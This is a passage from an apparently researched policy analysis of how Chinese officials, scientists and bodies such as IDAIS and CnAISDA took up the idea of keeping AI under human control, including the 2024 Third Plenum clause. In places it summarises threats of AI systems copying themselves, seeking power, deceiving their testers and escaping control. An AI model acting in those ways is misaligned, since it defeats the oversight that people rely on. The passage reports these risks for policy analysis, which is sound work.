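Chinese diplomats took up the idea next. Xinhua (2022) reported that in November 2022 they submitted a paper on AI ethics to a Geneva meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The English version of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) asks governments to require developers to ensure that AI "is always under the control of humans". It treats human control as a duty of the organisations that build AI, whereas the Norms had put the phrase beside the rights of users.

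A week later Zeng Yi, a member of the expert committee, explained the paper in *China Daily*'s global edition. In *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, Zeng (2022) wrote that the paper drew on China's own experience, and he listed the 2019 Principles and the 2021 Norms among the relevant documents. A committee member himself thus linked the committee's work to the diplomats' paper, although a commentator praising a new policy has good reason to stress continuity. Zeng also changed the wording, writing that AI should remain under "meaningful human control", a term familiar from debates about autonomous weapons.

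Xi introduced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, and it contains the same sixteen characters. The sentence they appear in calls on "research and development entities" (研发主体) to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data and keep AI under human control. The sentence before it calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. This context is closer to the scientists' concerns than the 2021 passage about users' rights. Sheehan concluded that the Initiative had turned a line from one ministry's committee into a principle endorsed by the top leadership.

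The drafters of the Initiative almost certainly worked from the committee's texts, or from papers derived from them. Besides the phrase itself, the Initiative repeats a clause from the 2019 Principles about "protecting social security and respecting human rights and interests" (以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提). It also calls for AI that is "auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy" (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖), the same four terms in the same order as in 2019. The 2021 Norms list six terms. But most of the shared wording concerns fairness, privacy and the general good, so the drafters may have borrowed the committee's language wholesale without giving special thought to human control.

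The Norms also influenced domestic procedure. Under the April 2026 guideline, reviewers are to focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). These are three of the six headings in the Norms, including the one that contains the phrase about human control.

Xi himself used the phrase on 17 July 2026, in his opening address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The speech covered open innovation, safety/security, cultural diversity and global governance. Under safety/security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and ensure that AI is always under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). He was addressing all countries, so the responsibility now extended to states as well as developers. Near the end, he added that the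 faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控) must improve.

That last remark may matter more than the older phrase. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called it Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the danger at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. She also noted his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which could indicate concern about flaws within the models. But she was not sure he meant what AI safety researchers mean. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

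Observers at the conference also disagreed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and says a leading safety researcher joked that they "could have been written by me". His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information. Both could be right if the leadership's language has changed faster than the regulators' daily work.

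Xi also had reasons to talk about control that did not depend on scientists' advice. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out in the *Forum* that Chinese officials had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind. By July 2026 Chinese models were approaching the frontier, and China wanted to lead international governance. Showing concern about shared risks would help it do so.

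### Other possible sources of the phrase

Diplomats were arguing about "human control" long before the committee wrote its Norms. In a paper for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao Guangyu and Su Shi trace the debate to talks on autonomous weapons that began under the UN weapons convention in 2014. Countries disagreed over how much control people needed over the use of force, and what form it should take. This is a different question from whether an AI system might escape. A drone that chooses its own targets lacks human control in this sense even if it works exactly as its designers intended and they can switch it off.

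China's position on weapons resembles the Norms. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, issued by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in December 2021, called for weapon systems to be "under human control", with people able to suspend them at any time. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said the paper drew on years of discussion under the UN weapons convention, according to Huanqiu, a state-run news site. The paper came out three months after the Norms, so it cannot have been their source, but those discussions could have influenced both.

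The military paper influenced the diplomats' paper of November 2022. The later paper cites the earlier one, and both warn against the premature use of technologies "that may cause serious consequences". In the 2022 paper, this warning comes directly before the demand for human control. So by 2022 the phrase had been passed on by at least two routes, one through the science ministry's experts and another through arms control. The military texts kept their own Chinese wording. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, China called for 确保由人控制相关武器系统, "ensure that humans control the relevant weapon systems".

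Foreign scientists had used similar language. The *Asilomar AI Principles*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, state that research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". A Chinese translation on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computer science department renders "undirected" as "not under (human) control" (不受(人类)控制). Chinese computer scientists could have encountered the idea in these principles, in the weapons debate, or in Bostrom's writing on superintelligence. An expert on the committee might well have known all three.

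The surviving texts are therefore good evidence that officials reused the committee's wording, but they do not show why the committee chose it. Xue signed a paper on the irreversible loss of human control in 2023, and Zeng spoke of extinction the same year, but neither fact establishes what members were thinking in 2021. The texts also do not show whether scientists were involved in the later steps. Xi's speechwriters could have copied the phrase in 2026 from the Initiative he had introduced three years earlier, without consulting a scientist.

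## What did international meetings and China's own safety network add?

Chinese scientists also took their concerns to officials through meetings with foreigners. The main series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023. There the scientists developed proposals for red lines and warning thresholds, and at least twice they presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials. Some of the same language reappeared in February 2025 at the Paris launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which involved several of the same people.

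### How IDAIS works

At each of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a few dozen scientists, governance scholars and company executives talk for two or three days and draft a joint statement. Participants don't have to sign it, and only some signed the first one, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) co-hosted a meeting in China in 2024, and Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, co-hosted another there in 2025.

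The two meetings in China matter most for policy because scientists presented to senior officials at both. On the second day in Beijing, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads and discussed existential risk with them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The Shanghai meeting also ended with a presentation to senior officials. The accounts of these meetings are rare public records of scientists raising loss of control with officials face to face. But IDAIS doesn't name the officials or their ministries, and the report of their enthusiasm comes from the organisers. That enthusiasm may have been politeness towards eminent scientists, and it didn't commit the government to anything.

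| Meeting | Main requests | Signatories among the seven scientists and scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown procedures | Yao, Zhang, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng, Fu |
| Venice, September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, emergency plans | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng, Fu |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that countries can verify | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu |
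| London, April 2026 | Defences against cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang, at least |

### What the statements asked for

The first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, produced a statement warning of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", according to Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with every copy. Shutting down every copy is hard if an agent has copied itself to machines its owners don't know about. The signatories also proposed monitoring large data centres, which would help only if the copies were running in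 one. Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, signed along with Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi.

In Beijing five months later, the participants spelled out what the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
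- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
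- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Replication, power seeking and deception belong to loss of control, while help with weapons is misuse. A cyberattack could be either, depending on whether a person ordered it. The rule on deception protects the other four, because a model that can fool its testers could pass every other test. Some of the wording would be hard to enforce, since nobody has defined how much power is "undue". The signatories acknowledged that they needed better measurement methods and wanted them ready before any system came close to a line. Under their proposal, developers would have to show through tests or mathematical proofs that their systems would stay within the lines, and countries whose rules fell short of a common standard would lose access to global markets.

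Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, 13 of them from Chinese institutions and companies. These 13 included five of the seven scientists and scholars (all but Gao Wen and Zhou), as well as Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI and Yang Yaodong of Peking University. The other four came from business: Zhang Peng, head of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, head of the AI company RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning. Zhipu and ByteDance would have had to obey the rules, so Zhang Peng's and Li Hang's signatures are more surprising than the professors'.

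IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes early-warning thresholds so that regulators can act before a system crosses a line. Each threshold is a level of capability at which a model might be close to crossing one. For the rule against self-copying, a regulator might set the threshold at the point where a model can rent a server and move files to it in a test but still fails to start a working copy. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to produce a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve that case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

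The Chinese signatories in Venice also included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng took part remotely.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists extended their warnings from future systems to existing ones, concluding that some were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which supplies drafters to the CAC. IDAIS had therefore reached the kind of specialist who drafts rules, though the signatures don't show that Wei or Hu brought the statement into any drafting work. Zhou attended, but the published list includes neither him nor Zeng.

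According to Tsinghua AIR's copy of the London statement of April 2026, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted these levels set in a legal agreement because they considered voluntary promises insufficient. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, since a developer cannot recall a model after release. This would especially affect China, where many of the leading developers of such models are based. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end.

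### China at the Bletchley summit

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after the first IDAIS meeting. It invited China despite considerable controversy. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent also took part.

China signed the summit's declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The governments recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and mentioned unintended problems of control. China had therefore endorsed language similar to, but far milder than, the statement Yao and Zhang had signed at Ditchley Park.

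China's signature is weak evidence of what its leaders believed. The declaration imposed no specific duties on Chinese developers, and governments with very different views signed it. Refusing would have set China apart from the United States and the other governments there. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told Elon Musk afterwards that China had signed "the same communique that everyone else did" and called it "a good start", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*.

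Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to take part. It had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative weeks earlier and wanted other countries to take its proposals seriously. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) groups the Bletchley signature with a joint statement with France and a planned dialogue between governments on AI. A government seeking influence over international rules would have done all three, whether or not its leaders feared losing control of AI.

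The summit had a more lasting effect through the first government AI safety institutes, which Britain and the United States announced there. China had no part in this, but some Chinese scientists began to want an institute too.

### From a conference panel to CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study of CnAISDA, found no immediate sign of a Chinese safety institute until June 2024. That month, BAAI's annual conference included a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western participants. After comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a Chinese institute. In July, the 2024 Decision encouraged them further by calling for an AI safety/security oversight system.

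Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's official institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and he later led the Beijing city institute. In September, at the United Nations, he showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as the rough equivalent of a safety institute. This is the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so someone had probably chosen the name, or at least proposed it, five months before the launch.

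Because of the delay, China had no national institute to send to the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States hosted in November 2024. China also wasn't a member of the network. Researchers at Fu's centre, Tsinghua CISS, had predicted that the meeting would set a new direction for global AI governance.

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's Tsinghua institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. The organisers brought existing institutions together in a network, as Canada, France and India had done, rather than choosing between the rivals. Members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is a more surprising member because it has little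 connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry.

As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Some members test AI models, but they did so before they joined.

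Its relationship with the government is also unclear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support" but did not say which department provided it. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which had recently become more active in AI governance. The head of an NDRC centre spoke at a CnAISDA event that July, but so did a deputy mayor of Shanghai, and officials often speak at events their departments don't sponsor.

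### The Paris text

At the launch, CnAISDA distributed a document with six proposals for international cooperation. One is to establish scientific consensus on risks and red lines and, in the English version, to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The Chinese version calls only for giving early warning (进行预警) about such systems. This is weaker because it doesn't require anyone to fix a level in advance, which would let outsiders tell when a model has reached it.

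The drafters could have used an existing Chinese term for the omitted phrase. The official Chinese translation of the Venice statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), uses 预警阈值, "early-warning threshold". The drafters may have softened the wording for readers at home, or they may have written a shorter Chinese sentence that a translator familiar with IDAIS then expanded.

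Other passages in the Paris text almost certainly draw on the IDAIS statements. The signatories in Venice called for further scientific consensus "on risks and red lines", and the Chinese wording in the Paris text is almost the same (在风险和红线方面进一步建立科学共识). Both texts describe countries setting up safety institutes one after another to advance "evaluation, research and standard setting" (测评、研究和标准制定). The Paris text also calls for means of curbing the distribution and operation of dangerous models, a phrase that goes back to the Beijing statement.

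The drafters borrowed from the government as well. They took the opening words, about AI as a new area of human development, from the Global AI Governance Initiative, along with a slogan about joint contribution and shared benefits and a list of terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who might use AI. The government also influenced the choice of the United Nations as the central forum, with safety institutes in a supporting role.

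The Paris text leaves out much of what the scientists had asked for, though. It includes no compulsory registration of models, no expert approval before further training and no penalties for countries with weak rules. The signatories in Beijing had wanted a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, but the Paris text only encourages countries to invest more.

This is strong evidence that IDAIS language reached a body with official backing, but much weaker evidence that the language persuaded any official. Yao, Xue and Fu had signed the Venice statement and then helped to build CnAISDA, so they were largely repeating their own words. The Politburo readout two months later matters more, because it used similar language and came from outside their circle.

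### Foreign ideas or a seat abroad?

Singer and colleagues regard CnAISDA as a case of AI safety ideas spreading from one political system to another without a treaty. Chinese scientists met foreign colleagues, learned about the British and American institutes and adapted the model to Chinese politics. The study also supports a less flattering view, that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The evidence for this is that CnAISDA launched in Paris, has an English website and has no apparent testing role at home.

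The best argument that CnAISDA is more than a diplomatic front is that the Paris text discusses extreme risk. By early 2025 other governments were losing interest in the subject. When France and India announced their institutes in January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have left out existential risk too if it had only wanted to fit in, so CnAISDA's founders evidently included it because they cared about it.

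But the founders and the government may have wanted different things. Officials could let Yao and Xue write about existential risk in Paris, where it did the government no harm, while keeping CnAISDA away from Chinese companies. Even as a diplomatic project, CnAISDA has faced obstacles. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and has shown little interest in working with Chinese safety researchers. Britain and Singapore have been more open, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing models for weaknesses.

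Fu's own case for CnAISDA shows that CnAISDA didn't adopt every foreign view. In her *South China Morning Post* article, she disagreed with Bengio, who considers open-source models potentially dangerous. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Her position was also convenient for China, because many Chinese companies release such models.

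### CnAISDA since mid-2025

CnAISDA's best-documented work since Paris is a plenary session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting there ended. Yao and Geoffrey Hinton attended both, taking the subject from a private meeting to an official conference. According to the technology news site ITHome (2025), CAICT, Tsinghua and two other CnAISDA members used the session to release a new version of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, with added sections on frontier risks and international cooperation. The release is CnAISDA's clearest connection to domestic practice, although an industry alliance had written the original commitments in December 2024, before CnAISDA existed.

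On the same day, China's premier, Li Qiang (not the legal scholar of the same name behind the Tsinghua glossary), proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Geopolitechs (2025) summarises his speech as calling for making AI accessible to everyone, innovating together and governing AI jointly, so safety was only part of the programme. The 2023 Initiative had already supported discussing an international body within the United Nations before CnAISDA was founded.

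There is no good evidence that the new organisation has taken over CnAISDA's role, and the two have different purposes. Li proposed his organisation on behalf of the Chinese government as a way for countries to cooperate on AI, including its development. CnAISDA gives Chinese scientists a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, so that they can compare tests and discuss red lines with those institutes. Still, the new organisation could draw official attention away from CnAISDA and towards sharing technology with poorer countries. Governments have shown more interest in such sharing than in safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that, in consultations before one international meeting on AI in the summer of 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety.

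## What did the 2024 Third Plenum say about AI safety, and where did it come from?

The 2024 Decision deals with AI safety in half a sentence. The Party's Central Committee adopted the Decision, a programme of about 300 reforms to finish by 2029, at its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024. The wording and official explanations of that half-sentence support a more modest conclusion than that of many foreign observers, who took it as the best evidence so far that the scientists' warnings had reached the top of the Party.

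### Twelve characters and their translations

The clause on AI safety in the Third Plenum's Decision, as reproduced by Beijing Institute of Technology (2024), is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The Party's official English version, quoted in Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". A literal translation would be "establish an AI safety/security supervision and regulation system".

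The official version is softer in one respect because it translates *jianguan* (监管) as "oversight", which could mean little more than keeping watch. *Jianguan* is the ordinary Chinese word for what a regulator does, including inspecting companies and enforcing rules.

The official English translation is more definite than the Chinese, because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Concordia AI points out that the translators chose "safety", whereas translations of some earlier official documents had used "security". Their choice shows how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause, but not necessarily what the drafters meant.

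### Where the clause stands

The clause comes at the end of item 51, on public safety/security, in the national security part of the Decision. The item starts with emergencies and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. Its last sentence calls for a stronger cybersecurity system and for the new system for AI.

Sheehan infers from this list that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He may be right, but the list is mixed. Food and drug inspectors spend most of their time on ordinary failures, such as a contaminated batch of milk powder, and the clause appears in the same sentence as cybersecurity rather than disaster relief. Item 51 could therefore cover a hospital chatbot that recommends the wrong dose as easily as an agent that evades shutdown.

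In item 51, the drafters used the verb "establish" (建立) only for AI. For everything else, they wrote that China would improve or strengthen something it already had. By then, the CAC had been registering and assessing chatbots under existing rules for about a year, so the drafters evidently either didn't regard those rules as an AI safety system or wanted to combine scattered rules into one.

The Third Plenum decision calls for regulation, early warning, prevention and control (监管预警防控) in biosafety. The next sentence, on AI, calls only for regulation. This suggests that a sudden catastrophe may not have been the drafters' main worry about AI.

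The Decision covers generative AI in a separate clause in item 40, in the part on culture. The Central Committee promised there to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" (完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制). The sentence before it is about managing news propaganda and online opinion together, and the one after it includes protecting children online. The drafters therefore treated chatbot output as a media question and put it well away from AI safety. Sheehan concludes from this "with confidence" that the safety clause isn't about content.

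The Decision mentions AI in two other places, as a strategic industry that deserves support and as a field for cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The safety clause is the only one of the four references that does not mention promoting the technology.

### How the Party drafted the Decision

Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from Xi's speech to the plenum, *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*. In November 2023 the Politburo decided to set up a drafting group. Xi led it, and his deputies were Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, who were also members of the Politburo's Standing Committee.

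On 27 November the Central Committee asked local governments, departments and other bodies for their views on the plenum's agenda, and their replies included suggestions for specific reforms. The drafting group first met on 8 December. On 7 May 2024 the leadership sent the text to selected Party members, including retired leaders. It also sought comments from China's minor political parties, the national business federation, prominent people outside any party, companies, "scholars, and experts". The group received 1,911 comments and suggestions and made 221 changes. The Standing Committee reviewed drafts at three meetings and the full Politburo at two.

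Xi did not name the scholars and experts, and there is no public evidence that any AI scientist took part. One of the seven scientists and scholars may have commented on the draft. But the Decision's 60 items range from farmland to the army, so most of the experts probably worked in other fields.

The clause could have come from a ministry's reply to the November notice, from the drafting group itself, or from a comment on the May text. A ministry seems the most likely source, given Sheehan's earlier finding that the CAC takes its favoured issues to the Central Committee for approval, but it could have been a ministry other than the CAC. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that regulators were fighting over who should control AI policy, and that the industry ministry had told researchers to test models for threats to humans. A line in a Central Committee decision would have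 helped any ministry that wanted that control.

The dates make some popular explanations unlikely. Andrew Yao gave his warning in Shanghai in July 2024, when the plenum text had been out for comment for about two months, and Xi's letter praising Yao's work is from June. Either could have influenced a late revision, but neither was probably the source of the idea.

Earlier events fit better. In January 2024, a month after the drafting group first met, the premier, Li Qiang, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI. Li sat on the Standing Committee that reviewed the drafts. In March, the scientists at the Beijing meeting of IDAIS presented their own red lines to senior officials. The Economist reports that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had already warned Xi about catastrophic risks from AI when he visited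 Beijing in July 2023, four months before the Politburo set up the drafting group.

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of Xi's deputies in the group that drafted the Decision, compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car. He also called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a probable danger with serious effects. Ding may have already held this view when he helped draft the Decision, or he may have been following the policy it set.

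Xi gave the clause some prominence. When he summarised the security measures for the plenum, he mentioned only two from item 51, emergency response and AI oversight. He left out workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. He may have mentioned the AI measure simply because it was new, while the others improved existing systems.

### What officials said it meant

Xi didn't say which dangers the new system was meant to address. Over the following weeks, a Party study guide, the head of the CAC and an article in the Party's newspaper gave some indication.

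| Text | Risks it names | Does it name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's explanation to the plenum | None | No |
| Study guide, Question 97 | Jobs, law and ethics, privacy, international norms, "unpredictable" risks | No |
| CAC director's interview, 12 August 2024 | Leaks of personal data, false information, breaches of intellectual property | No |
| *People's Daily* article | Safety risks of large models | Comes closest, with a call for "controllability" |

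*100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a study guide for officials that the Washington think tank CSIS has partly translated, gives the fullest explanation. Publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments compiled its hundred or so questions and answers. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, says that Xi and other members of the Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. Their involvement gives the guide authority, but it doesn't show that Xi worked on the entry about AI.

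Question 97 asks why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety, and the answer gives three reasons. First, AI is advancing quickly and could disrupt employment, ethics, privacy and relations between states. Second, growth must not come at the expense of safety, so regulators should act in advance instead of following the old pattern of "development first, governance later". Third, China should help lead global governance, since the United States, the European Union and Britain are all taking their own steps.

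The compilers come closest to mentioning loss of control in the second reason, where they tell officials to assess "unpredictable security risks" (难以预料的安全风险) and look for blind spots in each disruptive innovation. That phrase would cover an AI system that escaped its operators' control, but also a fault in trading software that crashed a stock market.

An official explanation of the 2024 Decision summarises Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative but omits its line about human control. Instead, it twice uses his more ambiguous 2018 slogan, "safe, reliable, and controllable". It ends with the hope that AI will always develop in a direction that favours the progress of human civilisation. That wording comes from the 2019 Principles of Xue Lan's expert committee, probably by way of the Initiative. The Principles also had a sentence about human control, which the explanation does not include.

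The Economist made the guide sound more alarmed than it is. In the magazine's account, AI must always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind". In the Chinese text, the two ideas are in separate paragraphs, and the remark about mankind introduces the list of foreign regulations. The Economist also quotes the guide as rejecting "uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety. The Chinese term (粗放增长) comes from economics and means growth that depends on using more resources rather than using them better. The compilers were applying a familiar criticism of China's old economic model to AI.

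Sheehan describes an "official explainer" that mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". This description closely matches Question 97, so the two are probably the same text and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, gave his interpretation in an interview with Xinhua, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarises. He began with developing China's own large models and computing power and guiding the use of AI across the economy. On safety/security, he promised standards for testing and emergency response, and named only risks his agency already dealt with. This is not surprising, since the interview was about how the Decision affected the governance of cyberspace. But companies that answer to the CAC would have to follow its interpretation, whatever the drafters intended.

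The article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closest to the scientists' concerns. Sheehan reports that it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for advanced technology to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". "Controllability" is easier to interpret here than in Xi's slogan because the writer was discussing the models themselves. But the article was an opinion piece, so its publication shows that the editors found the argument acceptable and doesn't show that the leadership had adopted it.

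The AI safety clause that the Central Committee approved at the plenum didn't mention loss of control, but the subject wasn't taboo. On 17 July, while the plenum was meeting, the state news agency Xinhua published an article about AI agents that might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. According to Concordia AI, the article cited the *Science* paper on extreme risks that Yao and Xue had co-written.

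### Scientists, censors or emergency planners?

The Economist treated the clause as a success for the scientists. It described a small group of eminent researchers "with the Communist Party's ear", led by Yao, pushing back against officials who wanted faster development, and called the plenum Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took their fears seriously. Sheehan's first comment, quoted in Bit Wise, was that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership and that it intended to act. Ng called the clause one of the strongest public signals of such concern. By late August, after reading the official explanations, Sheehan was describing a "mixed picture".

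The order of events supports this reading. Prominent scientists warned of catastrophe in 2023 and early 2024, and the Party then asked for a new regulatory system for AI and listed AI among threats to public safety. But the clause includes none of the scientists' specific proposals, such as red lines, registration of powerful models or a minimum share of research budgets for safety. The risks in Question 97 aren't specific to the scientists' warnings either, since an economist or a privacy lawyer could have listed most of them. The Economist is right that the clause refers to the technology's "potential to endanger humans", but the same item also covers contaminated food, so being listed there doesn't necessarily imply a catastrophic risk.

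The Economist's own reporting suggests another explanation for the wording. It found that most security officials thought falling behind the United States was the bigger risk, and that the science ministry and economic planners wanted to move faster. These officials could accept a promise to establish a regulatory system as long as it didn't specify what the system would restrict.

China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, interprets the clause differently, linking it to content control. It presents the planned safety system as part of the effort to improve the management of generative AI. The text gives little support for this reading. The two clauses are eleven items apart, in different parts of the Decision, which uses "improve" in one and "establish" in the other. Question 97 doesn't mention false or politically objectionable content.

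The better evidence that the clause covers content control comes from regulators. Zhuang listed false information among the dangers, and his agency had long treated censorship as a matter of *anquan*. The agency could use the clause to justify more content control even if the drafters had meant something else.

China Media Project also traces the idea of a safety system to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and this claim is better supported. Xi used the Initiative to recommend risk-based testing to other countries a month before work on the Decision began, and the clause may simply have applied his advice in China.

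The text fits best with ordinary public safety planning. On this view, the leadership saw a powerful technology spreading quickly and added it to the list of things that need a regulator, along with medicines and computer networks. This would explain the clause's position, the word *jianguan* and the wide range of risks in the study guide. Zhang and Li, economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discuss the clause in these terms in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (2025). They regard such a system as a necessary response to AI's risks, but they also expect it to remove institutional obstacles and release new sources of growth, and Yao would be unlikely to describe a defence against extinction that way.

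Planning alone doesn't explain why the drafters added AI to the list in 2024. The scientists' warnings may be one reason, but ChatGPT and its Chinese competitors had also made AI much more urgent for every ministry. This evidence doesn't show how much each mattered, because the scientists became more outspoken at the same time and for the same reason. If the scientists did persuade the drafters of something, it was probably the general point that AI can endanger the public, since the clause would make sense even if there were no risk of machines escaping control.

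Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* later called the clause vague. At the start of 2025, Concordia AI still couldn't tell whether the government would implement it through a national AI law, new institutions or only technical standards.

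## What did the Politburo's April 2025 study session say about AI risk?

On 25 April 2025, nine months after the plenum, the Politburo held a study session on "strengthening the development and regulation of artificial intelligence" (加强人工智能发展和监管). Xi Jinping's published remarks included a paragraph on risk, which usually gets only a sentence or two in texts at this level. How much that paragraph shows about the scientists' influence depends on how the Party prepares these sessions.

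### How the Party prepares a session

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the sessions in December 2002. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, describes a standard format of about two hours, with 80 minutes of lecturing, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and 10 minutes of closing remarks by the General Secretary. Politburo members and senior Party bodies can propose topics, and the General Secretary presumably makes the final choice.

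*The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) describes how the lectures are prepared. A ministry assembles a team of researchers, who usually have three months to write the lecture. Sometimes several teams compete, and the lecturer hasn't always written the text. Two Party offices check the final version. Officials then attend two or three dress rehearsals, where they advise the lecturer on everything down to volume and pace.

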